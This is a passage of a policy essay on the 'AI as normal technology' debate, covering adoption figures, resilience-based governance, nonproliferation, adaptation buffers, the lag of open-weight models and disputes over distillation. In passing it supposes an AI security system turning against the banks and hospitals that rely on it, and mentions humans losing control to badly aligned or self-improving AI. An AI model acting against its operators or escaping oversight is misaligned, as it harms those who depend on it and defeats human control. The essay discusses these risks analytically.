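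The essay's main evidence on adoption dates from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI. Adoption was faster than for the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI only occasionally, and it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or about 25% more output for each hour of use. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

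By 2025 the two sides were drawing opposite conclusions from surveys. The AI Futures Project cited one in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its members think the sepsis tool belongs to a time when a hospital had to buy a specialized program and train its staff. A doctor can now consult a chatbot without asking the hospital.

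In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that we learn little from knowing people have access to AI unless we also know how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. The American Medical Association had also found that most doctors used AI, but its count included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is so far below the 76% in the other survey that the two surveys probably covered different habits or different groups of doctors.

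Software is the best test so far because programmers have adopted AI quickly. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. Commenting on a chart that Anthropic published that September, Narayanan wrote that many companies now have AI write practically all their code. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that this would vastly increase output and make programmers obsolete. Instead, he wrote, companies release software moderately faster and still need programmers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan is judging his own theory, but many programmers would recognize what he describes.

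Suppose a new software feature takes 100 hours, with 40 for writing code and 60 for deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the feature still takes 64 hours, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 60. The theory would be in doubt if AI also took over most of those 60 hours.

Most of the striking AI news of 2026, such as the rapid progress in mathematics, concerns invention. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had already warned against treating a disappointing model as evidence for the theory or a breakthrough as evidence against it, because the stages after invention would be slow either way. That position is consistent, but it means that even spectacular progress in invention can't refute the main forecast.

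Rapid progress does count against the less important claim that invention has its own strict speed limits. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. Economy-wide data on hours of use and productivity could show whether the later stages have accelerated too, but figures from 2024 are too old to show this for the AI of 2026.

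### People who don't have to wait

The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, set the pace of adoption. This seems wrong for productivity, since one daring law firm can't do the work of all the others, but it may well be right for catastrophe, because a single reckless user could be enough to cause one.

Attackers are the clearest case, because a criminal doesn't need a hospital director's approval, a training program or a new law, and may accept a tool that fails nine times out of ten. So slow diffusion might delay a hospital's defenses without delaying the people who attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this in their essay. They want societies to be ready for sudden increases in attackers' abilities, such as AI that helps bioterrorists, and for the sudden spread of a powerful model through theft or open release.

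How quickly attackers are adopting AI is less clear. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, noted in July that AI capable of tricking people had been widely available for a few years, yet attackers had not completely transformed their work. He suggests that skilled attackers have less reason to change because they can already break into any organization. But in September Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report*, quoted a summary of cases in which AI agents increasingly did the scouting, break-ins and data theft, while people chose the targets and checked important results. Attackers may have started slowly, but they don't seem to need decades to adopt AI.

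### What would prove the forecast wrong

In July 2025 members of the two groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November they set out what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

Both groups thought AI could soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but that in 2029 it might still fail at errands such as booking a flight to Paris, because it can make bizarre mistakes that a travel agent never would. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that current AI should not run critical systems by itself, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. They didn't expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029, a forecast that already looks too cautious after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

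They even agreed, in a joint essay for Asterisk, that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) within a decade. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. When machines took over a task in the past, workers could move to tasks that machines did badly, but strong AGI would also be better than people at learning the new tasks.

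The two groups still disagree about whether this is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long experience in the world. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect AI companies to automate their own research first, and those companies face few of the barriers that slow down a hospital. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for strong AGI was 2030, Eli Lifland's was 2035 and Thomas Larsen's was 2033.

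The AI Futures Project updated its timelines in November 2026, as *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says AI may equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. He then expects it to speed up its own development so much that it matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

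In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor held that their argument for slow impact would survive even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They admitted in a footnote to their guide that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still. Narayanan (2026) made this exception part of the main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. He defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement.

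Narayanan told the conference that he wasn't worried about this possibility, and that nothing a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He explained why in his comment on Anthropic's chart. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, and automate many tasks without automating the whole process. Even an automated process may not produce faster progress, especially if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. But he accepts that people could lose control of the process if AI improved itself entirely without them.

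The new condition gives governments no clear sign to watch for, because dangerous progress might not involve a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project expects smooth but extremely fast growth, which it compares to the face of Mount Everest, continuous but dangerously steep. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has already doubled in speed without any obvious break.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks between them. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society.

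## 2025: resilience and diffusion as the aim of policy

If AI takes decades to change the economy, governments have time to prepare. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should use that time to make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. They also want governments to help people put AI to good use, because its benefits won't arrive automatically.

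*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* bases its thesis on the claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a company trains it. On this view, a government can act in many places besides the company that built the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect experts to keep disagreeing about the risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that a compromise would help. Suppose one side wants only five companies to have the most powerful AI and the other wants everyone to have it. Letting fifty companies have it would leave too many to watch closely and still shut out most of the world. So they look for policies that people with very different values can accept, and that do some good, or at least no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

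On this view, a policy is adequate if society can absorb the shocks AI brings without putting a few companies or officials in charge of the technology, and if people actually get the benefits. This standard assumes that the shocks will be ones a society can absorb, so someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone will not accept it.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor took their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), who in *Resilience* sort ways of governing a technology by whether they take effect before or after harm, and by how freely they let people go ahead with it.

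- Risk analysis comes before harm and is fairly permissive. Regulators estimate a danger from scientific evidence and reduce it to an acceptable level. This suits a new chemical, which a laboratory can test on cells and animals. But the results depend heavily on assumptions, and for some toxic compounds the same experiments have produced estimates that differ 1,600-fold.
- Precaution also comes before harm, but nobody may go ahead until they show that the technology is safe. Marchant and Stevens would apply it to experiments that make flu viruses more contagious. They complain that its supporters usually ignore the harm of doing without a technology and seldom say what evidence would satisfy them.
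- Liability comes after harm and makes whoever caused it pay. It suits crashes of self-driving cars. It works badly when the cause is hard to prove, as for someone who falls ill after breathing in tiny carbon tubes that many manufacturers use.
- Resilience comes after harm too, although people have to prepare for it in advance. It lets a technology go ahead and tries to keep the damage small and the recovery quick. In a storm, a resilient electricity system cuts off fewer homes and reconnects them sooner.

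Marchant and Stevens put AI under resilience. They wanted people to monitor it for early signs of danger and to build "kill switches" into applications in case they turned out to be harmful. They thought this was enough because they considered the risk of a superintelligence destroying mankind "diffuse and distant". Yet they accepted that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. Someone who now expects superintelligence within a few years could accept all four of their categories and put AI in the same one as the flu experiments.

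Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on Marchant and Stevens's argument that the risks of a new technology are hard to work out before people use it. That is probably true of AI, but uncertainty can support caution too. Marchant and Stevens think that precaution may deserve priority when a risk is highly uncertain but potentially large. They add that strong resilience reduces the need for precaution, which implies that a society with weak resilience needs more precaution.

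### The four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the measures they support into four groups:

1. Strengthen society in general, by protecting the free press, fair labor markets and other foundations of democracy. For example, a government could tax AI companies to support journalism.
2. Build the knowledge and skills that good policy and good defenses require. This includes research on risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government. A health ministry with its own AI specialists could check a company's claims about a diagnostic tool before buying it.
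3. Take precautions that would help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, reports of accidents and protection for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that an employer had hidden a failed safety test could then report it without losing a job.
4. Spread AI, and authority over it, more widely. Governments could encourage competition and open-weight releases, make AI widely available for defense, and divide regulation among several agencies. A town's water company could adapt an open model to look for flaws in its own control software.

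They call everything in the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning policies that help whichever forecast of AI is right. They don't claim this for the fourth group, and they admit that open releases and other ways of spreading AI, and authority over it, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course, although a government can't undo an open release the way it can repeal a competition rule.

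A no-regret policy may also be far from sufficient. Protection for whistleblowers would help in almost any future, but it would do little to reassure a person who fears extinction. And one measure in group 3, encouraging defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, might cause regret. If banks and hospitals came to rely on a system for their security and it turned against its operators, they would be worse off than if they had never used it. Encouraging adoption is also hard to distinguish from making AI widely available for defense, which Narayanan and Kapoor put in the group they admit is risky.

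### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation partly because they think governments can't enforce it. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 required.

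In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains the difficulty by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Some arms control specialists agree. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that nuclear-style safeguards are no longer enough now that people can run powerful models on their own hardware.

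Another objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If a country protects itself mainly by keeping a model secret, one theft can end that protection. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one flaw may expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows. Having fewer developers also gives those that remain more market power and leaves fewer researchers with the deep access that safety work requires.

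Narayanan and Kapoor even think that central control can make AI more dangerous. A company might want its chatbot to judge whether a question about poison is innocent. The chatbot would judge better if it could read the user's search history, so the company has a safety reason to give it more private information and more discretion. Enough such decisions could produce the powerful, autonomous systems that people feared.

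The argument about enforcement is strong against any attempt to keep a particular ability away from everyone forever, but much weaker against limits on the most advanced systems. Toner calls the ability to help a novice make smallpox a fixed-capability target, because the danger stays the same while the cost of reaching that ability falls. Policies with a frontier target apply to whatever systems are the most advanced at the time, and those need more and more computing power. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of groups able to assemble hundreds of thousands. So the case against nonproliferation does not show that a halt at the frontier would be unenforceable.

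The worry about single points of failure is a reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but it isn't a reason to abandon it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation draws attention away from sturdier defenses. That is plausible, but they don't show that governments would spend more on defense if they stopped restricting AI. Open release also doesn't guarantee variety. If one free model is clearly the best, thousands of companies may build on it, and their products may share its flaws.

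Whether nonproliferation concentrates the market depends on the restriction. A license that only five companies could afford would probably harm competition a lot. Removing detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from public models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also count as nonproliferation, would do much less harm, since few businesses need that knowledge.

They are least convincing on biology. They wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. The later experiment in which AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems suggests otherwise. Their better argument is that controls on dangerous materials work no matter how an attacker learned to use the materials, though this only helps countries that have such controls.

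In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also warned about government power, comparing AI to encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, proposed a back door for officials, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI would have to become more and more intrusive as models got cheaper. The comparison is a fair warning about mission creep, but AI might help someone start a pandemic, a risk that encryption never posed.

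Despite their opposition, they call export controls on chips a modest intervention and accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

A year before "AI as Normal Technology", Bernardi and colleagues proposed a similar approach, which they called adaptation. They asked how a society can reduce the harm from AI if it takes as given which models exist and who has them. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions, which addresses the cause of warming, from measures such as sea walls, which reduce the damage from the warming that still occurs.

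They describe harm as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, a person uses it in a dangerous way, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. A society can avoid the dangerous use, defend against the first harm, or remedy the damage afterward. These are some of their examples:

| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
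|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms maker's staff into revealing secrets | Make staff contact details harder to find | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Keep some false documents on the servers to mislead whoever buys them |
| Someone spreads fake videos before an election | Make election interference a crime | Label or remove AI-generated material | Investigate openly and, in extreme cases, hold the election again |
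| Institutions gradually leave important decisions to AI | Limit automation until the systems have proved trustworthy | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful AI systems from their positions |

This approach helps find measures that people might otherwise miss, especially remedies. It fits the first two threats better than the last. A government can remove an AI decision-maker only if people still have the power to do so, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that losing control to badly aligned systems could be an existential catastrophe.

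They define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself. For instance, they want companies to release their most advanced models in stages so that everyone else has time to prepare.

### Adaptation buffers

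Toner's proposal is mostly about that time. She observes that a new ability usually appears first in a few expensive, private models and later becomes available to anyone. She calls the gap an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, hospitals can fix their software, and governments can stockpile masks and expand their systems for detecting outbreaks.

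Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous ability, a limited and temporary kind of nonproliferation that Toner supports. Researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier. Suppose a private model can first break into hospital computers in January and a free model can do it the following January. Hospitals have 12 months to make repairs, or 18 if tests predicted the ability six months before it appeared. If the repairs take two years, they will be unfinished in either case.

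The example suggests a fairly clear standard of adequacy, although Toner doesn't put it this way: preparations for a threat should take less time than the buffer lasts. It also suggests that a government has a reason to seek a delay when preparations are running late, and that this reason lasts only until they are finished.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she thinks the world's chances are poor. Better techniques might also suddenly make widely available models much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. She limits her argument to misuse, because people have a lot of experience with dangerous tools but none with machines smarter than themselves.

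The buffer may be short. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to go from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They conclude that nonproliferation provides too little time to depend on, so investment in resilience is urgent. But a few months is too short to rebuild the control systems of a power grid or develop a new vaccine. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the gap, many defenses must be ready before anyone sees the ability they guard against.

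### How much resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest measuring the offense-defense balance in each field, rather than only what attackers can do, but they don't say what balance would be acceptable or how resilient a society has to be.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure resilience. It proposes collecting three kinds of evidence about a country. Vulnerability is how exposed the country already is, for instance through its reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what it could do right after an attack, which depends on things like medical stockpiles and how quickly people install security updates. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparation, such as training more security specialists.

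Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. This helped them identify some gaps, including weak security practices in government and too little stockpiling for health emergencies. But they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined how much resilience was enough. Many of the sources were rankings, and a country can rank first and still be unprepared. They considered adding loss of control but left it out because it was not yet defined well enough to measure a society's readiness for it.

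A government could set a threshold by specifying the shock, as bank regulators do when they check whether a bank could survive a severe recession. For example, it could require hospitals to keep treating emergencies for a week after an attack disables their computers, and hold drills to see whether they can. Outsiders could then check whether the standard was met. This approach would work only for disasters that people can imagine and rehearse, and the government would still have to decide how bad an attack to prepare for.

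There isn't much to measure at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested. By Marchant and Stevens's own reasoning, that is a reason for more precaution until they improve.

### Why governments underinvest

Governments have done surprisingly little, given how many people agree on these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan, answering the journalist Derek Thompson, blame the way governments work. To build resilience, a legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and help has to reach thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies. In the United States, many bodies can block or delay each step. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, because a president can often do it alone, and more satisfying, because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

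Administrative law adds to the problem. A resilient regulator would need to change course often, but IRGC's *Advancing Resilience through Law* (2018) points out that in most countries an agency must go through a slow and burdensome procedure each time. Even good information may not be enough. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge.

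All this is plausible, but it is a problem for people who want resilience to be the main defense. They reject nonproliferation partly because it would require unprecedented international cooperation, yet their alternative requires unusual competence from governments that, by their own account, lack it. Regulating a few hundred large data centers might be easier than protecting every hospital in a country.

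They have a good reply, which is that resilience is useful even if only some people work on it. A hospital that secures its computers is safer even if others don't, while a ban on dangerous models may achieve little if one country ignores it. The guide adds that if governments can't manage even the relatively easy measures that both sides support, they have little hope of managing the radical ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that neglect resilience to end up taking drastic action, at a higher cost and with worse results.

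### Diffusion

The other half of the standard is about benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* asks why some countries gain more from a new technology than others. Ding argues that how widely a technology spreads through the rest of the economy matters more than dominance of the newest industries, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. A common theory instead holds that countries pull ahead by dominating those industries.

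Japan is one of Ding's main examples. In the 1980s it led the world in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarizes Ding's explanation of why it didn't: American companies in ordinary industries made better use of computers, helped by a large supply of software engineers.

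Simple arithmetic makes it plausible that diffusion decides which country comes out ahead. If AI doubles the output of an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, total output rises by 2%. If it adds only 10% to the output of businesses that make up 60%, total output rises by 6%. The historical cases are a good reason not to judge a country's AI policy by its best model, though they are too few to prove that diffusion is always decisive.

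Some recent writers apply a similar idea to the rivalry between the United States and China. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, says that China is promoting cheap, open-weight models for other countries to adopt, on the theory that the leading AI power may not be the one with the strongest model. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, thinks Washington is missing this race, because African developers choose a model for practical reasons such as price and access. This differs somewhat from Ding's argument, because a start-up in Nairobi that builds on a Chinese model may give China influence but doesn't make Chinese factories more productive.

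Narayanan and Kapoor want better regulation, not simply less of it, to speed up diffusion at home. In 2000 an American law gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones, which helped people trust online commerce. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the number of drones and certified pilots rose quickly. Clear rules about who is liable when a doctor follows an AI's bad advice might similarly speed up the adoption of AI in medicine.

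Badly designed rules can have the opposite effect. If a law treats all AI used in insurance as high-risk, a program that reads scanned forms may need as much paperwork as one that rejects claims. If a law distinguishes only between decisions with a human in charge and decisions without one, a company gains nothing by inventing a better kind of partial oversight.

Governments can also pay for complements to automation, which become more valuable as it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest worker training, a more reliable electricity grid and open government data. These are public goods, like the clean air that Buterin wants, so companies tend to spend too little on them.

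Governments should use AI themselves, but carefully. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Not using it has drawbacks too, because people with questions about taxes or benefits already ask private chatbots, which are less accountable than a public office.

Diffusion and resilience can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is reassuring partly because institutions adopt AI slowly, and a policy that speeds up adoption gives institutions less time to adjust. The more hospitals depend on AI, the more will be in trouble when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor call the conflict between regulation and diffusion false, because good rules make people more willing to use a technology. That is often true, as it was for drones, but a hospital that buys AI to save money may not spend the savings on a backup.

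### Does "normal" mean inevitable?

Some critics on the left object to the aim itself. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal presents it as another step in a march of progress that people must accept. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who found that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in postwar America, and that engineers tried to anticipate what those in power wanted so that they could keep working. On this view, asking how society can adapt to AI ignores the question of who decided that society should adapt.

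*Resilience as the policing of critique*, from outside the debate over AI, raises a similar criticism. It examines how resilience programs, which often invite people to contribute local and practical knowledge, may exclude more fundamental criticism. In the case of AI, someone who loses a job to automation may be offered retraining but have no say in whether the employer should have automated the work.

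Watters is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They deny that technology determines its own future, expect normal AI to do serious harm, and want governments to compensate people who lose by it. Watters also doubts that AI works as its makers advertise, a doubt that is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of 2026. But even if AI works, it doesn't follow that people should have to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss slow adoption as the result of obstacles, but some of it may be a considered refusal. A school district might keep chatbots out of its classrooms because its teachers want children to learn to write first. That district would count as behind if progress were measured by diffusion, even if its students wrote better.

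## 2025 and 2026: open-weight models close behind the frontier

A government can do little about a model's weights once someone abroad has published them. In 2024, when NTIA wrote its advice on open models, the main question was whether the United States should allow them. American rules could have had a large effect then, because Meta's Llama 3.1 was one of the best open models in the world. Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open models, and people now argue mostly about how long any restriction could remain effective.

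### Chinese companies take the lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only four months earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, although it didn't match OpenAI's on the tasks in that study. An American ban on publishing weights would not have applied to DeepSeek, so R1 weakened the case for such a ban, even if it was slightly worse than OpenAI's model.

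R1 influenced the debate more than it affected people's work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for anything economically valuable. By contrast, the paper says, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. Moonshot also charges much less for Kimi K3 than American companies charge for competing models, according to Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

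Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Seven of those eight were Chinese. These figures probably overstate the role of open models in general, because they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

### How far behind the open models are

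The latest measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

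The best Chinese open model is almost three months ahead of the best American one. If the United States barred its own companies from publishing weights, most dangerous abilities would still become freely available just as soon, as long as Chinese companies kept publishing. The exceptions would be abilities in which an American open model led.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Because the gap changes daily, the research organization Epoch AI uses an average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October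 2025, so the gap has been short for years but doesn't seem to be closing.

Most of these numbers probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. As Epoch AI acknowledges, companies don't always release their best closed models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public tests but eight to ten months on the private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

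The gap also varies by subject. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open models of spring and early summer 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of such skills. The two methods differ too much to show whether the gap has grown again.

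The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If it doubled every three months, the same 4.4-month gap would mean tasks about 2.8 times as long.

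AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffer. Defenders should therefore plan for the low end of the estimates, about three or four months. Anyone who claims that open models have practically caught up needs to explain the higher estimates.

### American policy

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, strongly supported open models. It left the decision to publish weights to developers and told the government to create a supportive environment for open models, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. Besides the familiar reasons for openness, it argued that open models might become global standards and that the United States should want those standards to be American. It also told CAISI to evaluate China's best models and publish the results.

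Washington had become more worried by June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies responded to talk of wider limits with an open letter, warning that such limits would weaken competition and drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that American labs would have little reason to lobby against open models if they didn't see them as a competitive threat. That may be true, but the labs could still be right about the danger.

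In August the White House told the leading AI companies how the testing would work. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the testing covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Participation is voluntary, though executives think refusing would be risky. The White House had no plans to publish the rules, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

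Testing closed models but exempting open-weight ones seems backward, because a company can withdraw only the closed ones. Someone who judges releases by marginal risk could defend the exemption for now, since American open models are behind Chinese ones that anyone can already download, but not once an American company builds the best open model in the world. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government might later review open models that achieve a breakthrough. That would help only if someone noticed the breakthrough before the company published the weights.

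The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some duties, but not if they are frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

None of the American measures of 2026 reversed the Action Plan's support for open models, though the government has become less enthusiastic about them. In August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). Washington has also become stricter with Chinese models without banning them outright. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases and efforts to build up American competitors. By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which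 restricts American exports to the companies it names.

A ban on open-weight models would be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but people can copy weights over the internet in hours. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that real enforcement would have to cover paid online access to capable models as well as open weights, and would require licenses that gave officials lasting authority over what companies may release. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop. That is a fair request, and a supporter could meet it with a narrow rule, such as one covering only models that a specific test shows can help with biological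 weapons. But the rule would achieve little unless China adopted it too.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company might send a million programming questions to Claude, save the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. The company never sees Claude's weights, but it gets worked solutions that would be slow and expensive to collect from human programmers. AI companies routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from building competing models this way.

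In an advisory issued on September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several reasons.

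The answer matters a great deal to the claim that openness is unavoidable. If Chinese companies could build their models just as quickly without American ones to learn from, capable open models will keep appearing whatever Washington does. If they depend on distillation, American companies could widen the gap by protecting their models' outputs. A pause in the United States would also slow Chinese companies down, because they would soon run out of better teachers. That would weaken a common objection to a pause, which is that China would simply overtake. (Distillation can't explain everything, since a student that only imitated its teacher would have trouble beating it, and Kimi K3 came first in one ranking of models that build web pages.)

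Computer security provides some indirect evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than the newest American models when the British and American institutes tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If American models refuse most requests to attack computers, a model trained on their answers would have few examples of such attacks to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into these skills.

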